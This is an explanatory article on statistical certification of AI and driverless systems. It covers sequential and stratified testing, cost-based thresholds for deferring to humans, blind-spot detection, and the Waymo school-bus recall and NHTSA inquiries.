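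Wald's own version also has a lower limit, at which the certifier stops testing and rejects the system. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that its main benefit in road testing is allowing the certifier to stop or continue, since it seldom shortens the minimum test. They also found that an earlier proposal compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one, which reduces the driving needed but no longer limits how often an unacceptable system passes. Both rates in the comparison must be at least as strict as the threshold.

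Some anytime-valid methods need many more trials than others when failures are rare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple one that divides the allowed error among all possible stopping points, giving less to later ones. Its guarantee is sound, but its margin does not depend on how rare the failures are. At a 1% threshold and an error allowance of 5%, this method would need about 139,000 clean trials to certify a situation that Wald's test can certify after 332.

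Early stopping also assumes that the trials come in random order. In the reactor project, the testers found it convenient to run the simulated demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. Littlewood and Wright note that the testers then had to finish every batch before drawing a conclusion, because partial results did not come from a random sample.

In a newer application, the certifier tests only the chance that the next use will produce a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, assume that developers can repair a known failure, such as an AI agent deleting a database, or plan for its return. Their method bets repeatedly that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen level. The money grows with each session that brings no new kind and shrinks when one appears. Because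 many new kinds usually appear early, the method spreads its money over bets that start at different times.

Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. They had to sample an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A run with no failures would meet the same threshold after 29 trials, but here more sessions were needed because there were so many kinds of failure to discover.

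This approach gives developers credit for repairs, which Littlewood and Wright refuse to do. A second deleted database would not count against the agent. The bound also holds only if the chance of an unseen failure never rises during testing, and a careless repair could raise it. The bound is therefore useful for deciding when to stop searching for new problems, but a certifier concerned with total harm still needs a bound on all failures, including those the developer believes are fixed.

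### Certifying many situations at once

A driverless car or a language model usually needs certificates for many situations. Suppose a certifier runs the 299-trial test on 100 situations, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1%. On average, about five will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error equally among the situations. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 5% across 100 situations, each test must have at most a 0.05% chance of error. A clean run then needs 757 trials instead of 299. The correction works even if the results in different situations are related, because the chance of at least one false certificate is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

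Whether a certifier needs the correction depends on what they claim. Someone who certifies a single situation, and would have done so whatever happened elsewhere, can keep the ordinary 95%. Someone who tells the public that every certified situation is below the threshold is making a joint claim and needs the correction. A developer who tests many versions of a system on the same data and submits the best one also needs it.

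When there are many versions, it sometimes takes less testing to put them in order beforehand, test each at the full 95% confidence, and stop at the first one that fails. A false certificate is then possible only if the first unsafe version in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. To choose how soon a language model may stop reasoning and answer, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) fixes the order of its candidates before any test results are known. However, one unlucky result rules out every version further down the list.

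Priye and colleagues study how much such corrections lower the chance that a system that deserves a certificate will get one from a limited amount of data. They call this chance "availability", which is another name for the operating characteristic. They studied automatic gates that let an AI system act only when it seems reliable enough, with a separate certificate for each tool, type of content or group of patients.

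In the main example, the threshold is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the chance of obtaining a certificate should be 80%. This takes 179 trials for one group. With the Bonferroni correction, it takes 287 trials per group for five groups, 450 for 50, and 600 for 500. With 500 groups, each group needs only about three times as many trials as a single group would, but the total rises from 179 to 300,000.

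How close the system is to the threshold matters far more. With 50 groups and a 10% error limit, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the number of trials needed per group from 450 to 13,407. A system with a 9% error rate is still good enough, but showing that its rate is below 10% takes a very precise measurement. In a test with a language model that calls software tools, certificates were fully available when the required accuracy was 70% and almost unobtainable when it was 90%.

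One remedy is to divide the permitted error unequally, giving more of it to groups that are close to passing. The overall guarantee still holds if the certifier fixes this division before the certification test. When Priye and colleagues did this using the true error rates, the proportion of uses covered by a certificate rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 11.5 in the hardest cases. With rates estimated from a limited planning sample, the average gain was 1.1 points.

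Merging groups is another way to collect enough trials for each certificate. But when Priye and colleagues merged only related requests to a digital assistant, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. The groupings that made certificates easiest to obtain combined requests with little in common except similar estimated reliability.

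## How should the costs of the two mistakes set the threshold?

All the tests described so far use an acceptance threshold that someone has already chosen. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of a failure with the cost of continuing to ask a human.

### A threshold from two costs

Let H be the cost of an unacceptable outcome and A the cost of asking a human once, in the same units. If the system's failure rate is p, acting alone costs p × H per use on average. Asking costs A, assuming for now that the human never errs. The system should act alone only when

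p × H < A, which means p < A/H

The acceptance threshold is therefore A/H, the cost of asking divided by the cost of a failure. If asking costs £1 in staff time and delay, and a failure costs £10,000, the threshold is 0.01%. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would cost £1,000 per use on average if it acted alone. Even at 99.9% it would cost £10, ten times as much as asking. Acting alone becomes cheaper only above 99.99%.

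The threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other. A bad film suggestion might bother a viewer less than being asked, in which case the program never needs to ask, however often it is wrong.

Humans also fail, which raises the threshold. If the human's failure rate in the same situation is h, asking costs A + h × H, and the system should act alone when p is below h + A/H. This is a case of the more general rule in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. If the human fails 0.1% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. If asking were free, the system should act alone whenever it was at least as likely to be right as the human. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves this rule for a choice among several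 experts.

The relevant h is the failure rate of the person who would answer the request. A remote operator who has ten seconds and a camera feed may do worse than a driver in the seat. A certifier who assumes a high h without measuring it can justify certifying almost any system.

The cost of asking also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that refer cases to human experts with limited capacity, so the cost of a referral depends on how busy the experts are. If a long queue raises the cost of asking from £1 to £5, the threshold rises to 0.05%, and the system should act alone more often. But this is risky if a storm or a power cut caused the queue, since the system's failure rate may have risen too.

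### Expected rate or upper bound

Nobody knows p, so the certifier has to use an estimate. One option is the expected failure rate, which under a uniform prior is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials and falls below 0.01% after 9,999. The other is to require that the 95% upper confidence bound be at most 0.01%, which takes 29,956 clean trials.

The first rule makes sense if the total cost is proportional to the number of failures. A failure rate that is equally likely to be zero or 0.02% then has the same expected cost as one known to be 0.01%, so uncertainty about the rate does not matter in itself. After 9,999 clean trials, the uniform prior still leaves a 37% chance that the rate is above the threshold. The rule still allows certification because the rate is otherwise probably well below the threshold.

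The second rule needs no prior, but someone must choose a confidence level. It also passes far fewer borderline systems. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.01% passes the shorter test 37% of the time and the longer one 5% of the time. The extra 19,957 trials cost about £20,000 in requests to the human, as much as two failures.

The stricter rule's added expense is easiest to justify when the prior is doubtful. The expected rate reaches 0.01% after about 5,000 clean trials with the Jeffreys prior, but about 10,000 with the uniform prior, so two certifiers who both act on the expected rate could disagree about how much testing is enough. The stricter rule also makes sense when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A city can cope with one blocked ambulance a week, but a hundred in the same week would also delay patients whose own ambulances were never blocked.

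A further reason applies to anyone who certifies on behalf of other people. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) designed a gate to decide when a simple, easily audited model may replace a more accurate one. They set the gate with an exact upper confidence bound because a guarantee about the expected loss would still permit frequent violations in individual deployments. If ten hospitals install certified systems, three of the systems may be much too dangerous even though the average failure rate is acceptable, and patients at those three hospitals gain nothing from the good results elsewhere.

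An organisation has less reason to be strict if it makes many such decisions, bears the costs of both kinds of mistake itself and has good grounds for its prior. Using the expected rate then gives it the lower total cost.

### How much further testing is worth

Comparing only the consequences of the next use leaves out what the certifier learns by asking. Each monitored use is also a trial whose result may change the decision.

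Suppose the system in the example has completed 10,000 clean trials, and a million uses lie ahead. Acting alone is now slightly cheaper than asking, and certifying at once would save an expected £200. The certifier could instead keep asking for the next 10,000 uses and certify the system only if they are all clean. Under the uniform prior, the chance of that is about one half. If they are all clean, the expected failure rate falls to 0.005%, and each of the remaining 990,000 uses saves 50p on average, or £495,000 in total. If a failure occurs, the certifier goes on asking and saves nothing. The expected saving from waiting is therefore about £247,500, far more than £200.

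The best plan of this kind stops at about 19,800 clean trials in total. If only 10,000 uses lay ahead, the best plan would stop at about 13,300, because fewer uses would benefit from the testing. The best stopping point is later if the certifier may resume testing after a failure, because a failure is then less damaging to the plan.

So a certifier who cares only about expected cost should still test well beyond the point where acting alone has the lower expected cost, at least when the certificate will cover a lot of use. This assumes that the human catches every failure during testing and that nobody notices failures after certification. There is less reason to keep testing if the operator would detect later failures and withdraw the certificate, and no reason if no possible result would change the decision.

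### One decision to deploy or delay

Sometimes the choice is not between acting and asking on each use but between releasing a whole system and holding it back. Kaur derives a rule for this from the loss ratio, L. The certifier considers two possibilities, that the system is unsafe (with a high failure rate) or safe (with a lower one). Deploying has the lower expected loss when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe)

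The odds that the system is unsafe must therefore be at most 1/L. If a false certification is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the certifier should deploy only when those odds are 1 to 100 or lower.

The odds that the system is unsafe after testing equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results if the system is unsafe divided by their probability if it is safe. Certification therefore requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(L × prior odds). If an unsafe system fails in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The table shows how many clean trials are needed.

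| Loss ratio | Prior odds of "unsafe" 1 to 10 | Even prior odds | Prior odds of "unsafe" 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 458 | 915 |
| 100 | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1,000 | 915 | 1,372 | 1,829 |

The evidence required depends only on the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds that the system is unsafe. Making either one ten times larger therefore has the same effect. In the top left cell, the certifier already considers the system safe enough to deploy without a test, so that cell's prior odds need the most support. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the number of trials required in the middle of the table rises from 915 to 9,204.

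Douglas observes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from a statistics package. The customary 95% confidence level is therefore set without regard to the loss ratio or the prior odds. A clean test record at 95% confidence is 20 times as likely from a system that never fails as from one at the threshold. When choosing between those two systems, this is the right strength of evidence only if the loss ratio multiplied by the prior odds is 20. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, the right level would be 99%.

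The loss ratio follows from the costs of each use. Suppose again that asking costs £1 and a failure £10,000, that an unsafe system fails 1% of the time, and that a safe one never fails. Certifying the unsafe system costs £100 per use on average, instead of £1 for asking, a loss of £99. Refusing the safe one wastes £1 per use. The loss ratio is 99, close to the 100 in Kaur's example. If "unsafe" meant a failure rate of 0.1%, the ratio would be only 9.

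These figures apply when both mistakes last equally long. If a wrongly refused system is reviewed again after a month, but a wrongly certified one stays in use for a year before anyone notices, the loss ratio is twelve times as high. This is one reason to be stricter when monitoring stops after certification.

### Limits on total harm

A failure rate of 0.01% means 100 failures in a million uses. In the example, those failures would cost £1 million, the same as asking a million times. If costs add up, more uses raise both costs in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at A/H.

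If there is a limit on total failures, the threshold also depends on how often the situation occurs. If a city tolerates an average of one failure a year in a situation that a fleet meets a million times a year, the threshold is one failure per million encounters. Showing that a system meets this threshold with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. Adding a second fleet of the same size would halve the threshold for both, even if neither system changed.

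In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose dividing such a limit among the conditions a system will meet. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs, and require the sum to stay within the overall limit. For example, if the limit is 0.01% and a car's camera faces glare in 1% of uses, a failure rate of 0.5% in glare would take up half of the limit.

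Their example is an automatic braking system held to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They suggest planning the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. This would require about 2.3 billion billion samples at 99% confidence, because the inequality doesn't account for how rare the failures are. The exact method would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is also impractical. Testing alone may therefore be unable to verify that a system meets a failure budget, even a clearly stated one.

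### Referring individual cases

A certificate applies one decision to every case in a situation. A system that can tell easy cases from hard ones could do better by asking only about the hard ones. This is called classification with a reject option, and Chow worked out the best rule for it in 1957.

In Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and referring the case costs c. The system should answer when its most probable answer has a chance of error below c, and refer the case otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible labels and c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 80%, "negative" if it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. c is the same as A/H, but the system compares it with the chance of error in each case, not the average chance of error for the situation.

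The saving can be large. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of uses, ten times the threshold in the £10,000 example, but all its failures fall within the 5% of cases where its confidence is low. Asking only in those cases avoids the failures for 5p per use, instead of £1 for asking every time. But the method doesn't help when a car classifies an ambulance as an ordinary white van, because the car has no sign that this case is harder than the rest.

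Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. When a failure is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, the system must distinguish a 99.99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance. Checking that it can takes as many trials as certifying a low failure rate.

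When nobody can state the cost of a referral, there are two other ways to set the threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes capping the error rate among the cases the system answers, then having it answer as many as possible within that cap. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the share of cases referred when the bottleneck is how many cases humans can process.

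For language models, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a 50% threshold, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. At 99.99%, it would be 9,999. According to the paper, penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users.

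Stating the penalty doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

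Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had refused every question. A certifier can instead apply the threshold outside the model, to a corrected estimate of the model's confidence. When Moon tried this, raising the threshold could no longer lead to more answers. But a correction fitted to one set of questions worked less well on another. On that second set, applying a 75% threshold outside the model did worse than simply giving the model the option to say "I abstain".

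### Who should weigh the costs

Rudner argued that a claim needs stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse. This is now called the argument from inductive risk. The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that costs matter but thought they ruled out a single decision to accept a hypothesis. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and the claim that it contains no live virus does not specify who will receive it. Whatever the scientist decides will be wrong for either the children or the monkeys, so Jeffrey wanted scientists to report only a probability.

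Ten thousand clean trials might justify letting a robot move boxes in an empty warehouse but not letting it drive past a school. Anyone who publishes a test record should therefore include the number of trials and failures, because the word "certified" alone is of little use to a buyer whose mistakes would have different costs.

Douglas replies that value judgements enter before there is any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have classified the liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the third count, in 1990, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer and may weaken regulation, while calling them all cancers may cause needless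 expense. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the higher-dose slides also had visible liver damage.

Records of agreement can include borderline cases, such as a car that brakes a little late for a cyclist. Suppose a monitor records three of these in 30,000 otherwise clean trials. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.010% if they count as agreements and 0.026% if they count as failures. Whoever classifies them therefore largely decides whether the system can meet a threshold of 0.01%, even if someone else signs the certificate. Reporting both bounds would let the person responsible for certification make that decision.

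Some philosophers still reject the argument as an account of science. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that scientific standards of evidence are not arbitrary just because scientists can be wrong, and that letting social values set them invites wishful thinking. But they distinguish accepting a scientific claim from making a practical decision, and certification is a practical decision. Their warning about wishful thinking applies more to how failures are recorded than to where the threshold is set. A developer who stands to lose from a failed test has a reason to see a borderline action as acceptable, so the rules for counting failures should be settled before the trials begin.

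### Harms that people refuse to price

The rule p < A/H implies that enough saved requests can make up for a death. Many people object to this, especially when the harm is enormous or irreversible, or falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

If asking a human costs A, a failure costs H, and the human fails at rate h, the threshold for the system's failure rate is h + A/H. If the human never fails, a £1 billion failure and a £1 cost of asking give a threshold of one in a billion, and no feasible test could show that a system meets it. If the human sometimes fails, the threshold approaches h as H grows, so even an unlimited cost of failure does not rule out certification. The system must then be at least as safe as the human, with no allowance for convenience. Only a third option, such as not doing the task at all, could justify refusing both the system and the human.

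Another response is to prepare for the worst case with Wald's minimax rule, which chooses the policy whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. If the human never fails, this rule would never certify anything, because a dangerous system can pass any test by luck and always asking the human avoids that risk. Jeffrey called minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general policy, but he accepted that it might suit some decisions and admitted that nobody had explained which.

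Irreversible harm is a stronger objection to averaging. Expected cost is a sensible guide when savings on many uses can offset an occasional failure, but a failure that destroys the company or the town leaves no later uses to offset it. In such cases it is better to limit the chance that the failure ever happens. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million per use, regardless of the cost of asking.

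Consent raises a different problem. The company saves £1 each time its car doesn't ask, but the patient in the blocked ambulance bears the harm, and adding the two together hides the fact that they fall on different people. Douglas points out that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong even if the results are accurate, so consent limits which methods a scientist may use and is not just one more factor to weigh.

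A complete ban on imposing risk without consent would also keep human drivers off the road. Levy and Perl compare an acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects an implicit decision to tolerate some accidents for the sake of mobility. They want this acceptable rate to be public, fixed before testing, and set by a process defensible to the people affected.

A regulator who refuses to price a death can still cap the failure rate or the risk to any one person, but choosing the cap still involves a judgement about price. Allowing a 0.01% chance of a harm to save £1 makes sense on cost grounds only if the harm is valued at no more than £10,000. Almost everyone would find that figure far too low for a death, which is a reason to lower the cap.

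## How can a high agreement rate hide a dangerous case?

Even a well-chosen threshold applies to the average failure rate across a whole situation. A system may treat many circumstances as one situation, and it can be almost perfect in most of them but always wrong in a rare one.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the large white vehicles the car meets is an ambulance on a call. The car behaves acceptably beside all the others and fails beside every ambulance, so its agreement rate is 99.9%. A certifier who watches 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of seeing no ambulance and recording a perfect score. With 299 trials, the number required for a 1% threshold, the chance is 74%.

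Combining different cases into a single rate is known as pooling. If sub-case i makes up a share wᵢ of encounters, and the system fails in it at rate pᵢ, the pooled failure rate is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The rule of three limits only the overall failure rate. After n trials without a failure, a sub-case that makes up a share w of encounters could still have a failure rate of up to 3/(nw), or 100% if w is below 3/n. So 1,000 trials without a failure set no limit on the failure rate in a sub-case that makes up less than 0.3% of encounters.

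The bound is correct, since the car's pooled failure rate of 0.1% is below 0.3%. But the pooled rate can't reliably predict the total harm, because the mix of vehicles changes and some failures do more harm than others. Outside a hospital, the same car might fail 10% of the time. Blocking an ambulance adds one disagreement to the record, the same as braking needlessly for a delivery van. The pooled rate also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in one kind of case. Failures that all involve ambulances are easier to prevent than the same number scattered at random, because a siren detector might prevent them all.

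### Blind spots

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to find such hidden cases automatically. They considered a system trained in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. As a result, several real states look identical to the system, where a state is everything relevant at one moment, such as positions and speeds. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the action the system chooses there is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that correspond to it.

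Under this definition, a state is a blind spot if a monitor judges the system's own action there unacceptable even once, no matter how many times it was judged acceptable. The car that behaved acceptably nine times out of ten is in a blind spot. Even a hundred acceptable actions would not prove that the state is safe, because the next vehicle may be an ambulance.

The definition of a blind spot doesn't depend on how often the bad case occurs. A state in which one encounter in a billion goes wrong is still a blind spot, so the definition is stricter than any threshold that allows a failure rate above zero. It is useful for showing where a system might need help, but a certifier still has to estimate the failure rate and weigh the consequences.

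### How the labels are combined

In practice, most states have few labels, and some of the bad labels are mistaken, because a mismatch with a human driver's action may be harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handled this with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which researchers often use to combine conflicting answers from online workers. It needs no state whose true status is already known, and works as follows:

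1. Average the labels for each state to get a first guess at whether it is a blind spot.
2. Use these guesses to estimate what share of states are blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe states each receive a bad label. These frequencies make up the "confusion matrix".
3. Recalculate the probability that each state is a blind spot, giving each label a weight that reflects how reliable such labels seem to be.
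4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

If a monitor judges the system's actions directly, a safe state cannot receive a bad label, so the researchers fixed that frequency at zero.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of states are blind spots and that 10% of the labels in a blind spot are bad. If safe states never get bad labels, a state with one bad label in ten is certainly a blind spot, and a state with ten good labels has a 3.7% chance of being one. A bad label is weaker evidence when mismatches can also produce bad labels in safe states. If 5% of labels in safe states and 30% in blind spots are bad, a state with one bad label in ten has only a 4% chance of being a blind spot, while a state with three has a 74% chance.

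The algorithm is much less useful for very rare failures, because it applies the same confusion matrix to every blind spot. In the example with direct judgements, the matrix sets the expected share of bad labels in any blind spot at a tenth. After 100 good labels, the algorithm would put the chance of a blind spot at about three in a million. But if one vehicle in 1,000 in a state is an ambulance, there is a 90% chance that 100 labels will all be good. The algorithm can keep a minority of bad labels from being outvoted only if some bad labels appear in the data.

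The researchers then trained a classifier on the combined labels to predict blind spots among states that nobody had observed. This works only if blind spots tend to occur with something the system can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Because blind spots were rare, a classifier could have been right about most states by calling them all safe. To prevent this, they repeated the blind-spot examples until these were as common as safe examples in training. They then used separate data to set a cut-off that flagged a realistic share of states.

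### Two games

In the game Catcher, the system moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained it on good fruit only, then moved it to a version in which some fruit on the right-hand side of the screen was bad and it had to avoid them. The system could not tell the two kinds apart, and it lost 100 points for being directly under a bad fruit.

In FlappyBird, the system steers a bird between pipes. It learned to fly high and swoop down, but in the new version it had to fly low near certain copper pipes because of strong winds. It could not tell copper from steel, and the penalty for flying high near a dangerous copper pipe was also 100 points.

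The monitor was a program trained on the new version of each game, and no humans took part. In its strict form it accepted only the best action, and in its lenient form it objected only to the more serious mistakes.

Good labels were so much more common than bad ones that majority voting mostly predicted "safe". Dawid-Skene did much better than majority voting when the observed states were chosen at random, but the two methods did about equally well with demonstrations and a lenient monitor.

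The table shows how well the classifier found blind spots among Catcher's unlabeled states. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged states that are blind spots, with recall, the share of blind spots that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of the labels | Strict monitor | Lenient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, system's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions only compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
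| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed afterwards | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, actions only compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The nearly perfect scores come from using random states, which the researchers admit is unrealistic because people do not give feedback that way. Demonstrations did worse because a good player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations never show what the system would do underneath it. With corrections, the system heads towards the danger until the monitor steps in. Similarly, a long record of agreement with a careful driver may contain few of the dangerous situations the software would get into.

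The researchers also let the system ask for the right action whenever the classifier flagged a state. These are the results in FlappyBird, with rewards rounded to whole points:

| Method | Reward, strict monitor | Share of moves with a question | Reward, lenient monitor | Share of moves with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
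| Compared demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Always ask | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With corrections from the lenient monitor, asking on 14% of moves closed 58% of the reward gap between never asking and always asking, but the reward was still far below zero. With reviewed demonstrations, the system did worse than if it had never asked. The review had marked the opening states as safe, so the system flew high without asking and ran into trouble.

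These classifiers gave equal weight to precision and recall, which treats a needless question as just as bad as a missed danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that a different cut-off would suit cases where errors do more harm. For example, the state with ten good labels has a 3.7% chance of being a blind spot. Suppose one in ten encounters with a blind spot goes wrong, and each failure costs £10,000. Acting alone in that state then has an expected cost of £37, so if asking costs £1, the system should still ask.

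The team followed this work with a second paper for a 2019 conference, adding Besmira Nushi as a co-author. MIT News reported at the time that the next step was to combine the method with the usual testing of cars and robots.

### Waymo and the school buses

A hidden sub-case has since caused trouble on real roads. In many places in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off.

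NHTSA opened an investigation the next month based on a single media report. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage and what they had learned from Waymo, they thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles that December. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

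The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. At two million miles a week, the cars drove about 18 million miles in between and received one citation per 1.5 million miles. That rate would hardly show in an overall safety record. When Waymo announced the recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Violations per stopped school bus would be a more useful figure, but Waymo's recall report does not include how many buses its cars had met.

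The earlier miles were also weak evidence because the software changed. Waymo told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the first 100 million miles were driven by software without this fault. The total mileage combines different software versions as well as different kinds of encounter.

The incidents continued after the fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented by late November. The district wanted the cars off the road during school travel times. Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally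 Pass School Buses*. Some of the November incidents may have involved cars still waiting for the new software, but that cannot explain the January ones.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of these, which happened on January 12, 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

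Two different faults can therefore cause the same violation. The recall dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, while in January the car moved off after a human gave it a wrong answer. A certifier who treats "passing a stopped school bus" as a single problem might assume that fixing one cause also fixed the other.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding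 that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Neither side's figures are enough to tell how well the fix worked. The fault had affected most of the fleet for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by 75%. But the fix was meant to keep the cars stationary, and repeated violations show that something was still going wrong.

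Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March, a period that includes the summer holidays. Some violations don't lead to a citation, including the first event that Waymo linked to the fault.

### Testing each sub-case separately

The usual remedy for pooling is stratified testing, in which the certifier divides the situation into sub-cases and requires the system to pass a separate test in each. To be 95% confident that a car fails beside fewer than 1% of ambulances, the certifier must see it behave acceptably beside 299 in a row, and the car in the example would fail beside the first.

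If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance on a call, a car in ordinary traffic would have to encounter about 299,000 large white vehicles to meet 299 such ambulances. Testers could instead stage 299 encounters on a test track, but the results are useful only if the staged ambulances are enough like real ones.

The number of strata can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether children are nearby, give 1,024 combinations. Testing each one to the same standard would take 306,176 clean trials, even before correcting for certifying many situations at once. A certifier therefore has to select a few sub-cases. Sensible first choices are those where a failure would do the most harm or where the right action differs from the usual one, and a stopped school bus meets both criteria.

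Separate results can also be recombined for a new place. Suppose the upper bounds on the failure rate are 1% beside ambulances and 0.1% beside other large white vehicles. Where one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the pooled bound is about 0.10%. Outside a hospital, where one in ten is an ambulance, it is 0.19%. If each bound has 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The proportion of ambulances must come from real traffic, because a test that deliberately includes many ambulances does not reflect how often a car will meet them.

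A certifier who finds the dangerous sub-case may still be unable to certify the rest, because the car cannot tell ambulances from delivery vans. The certifier could refuse to certify any of the situation, require a siren detector, or divide the situation by something the operator does know, such as which streets are near hospitals, and keep the car off those streets.

Stratified testing is limited mainly because testers can't stratify by a feature they haven't noticed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe an earlier method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that groups similar inputs and concentrates the search for mistakes on the groups where they are most likely. This could reveal a sub-case that nobody had thought of, but only if the recorded data distinguish it. For example, two vehicles that produce identical data will always end up in the same group.

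Random sampling from real use can find sub-cases that nobody thought to list. A sample of 2,995 encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one from any particular sub-case that makes up 0.1% of use. If the system always fails in that sub-case, any such encounter will produce a disagreement, and investigators can look for what made the encounter different and test that sub-case separately.

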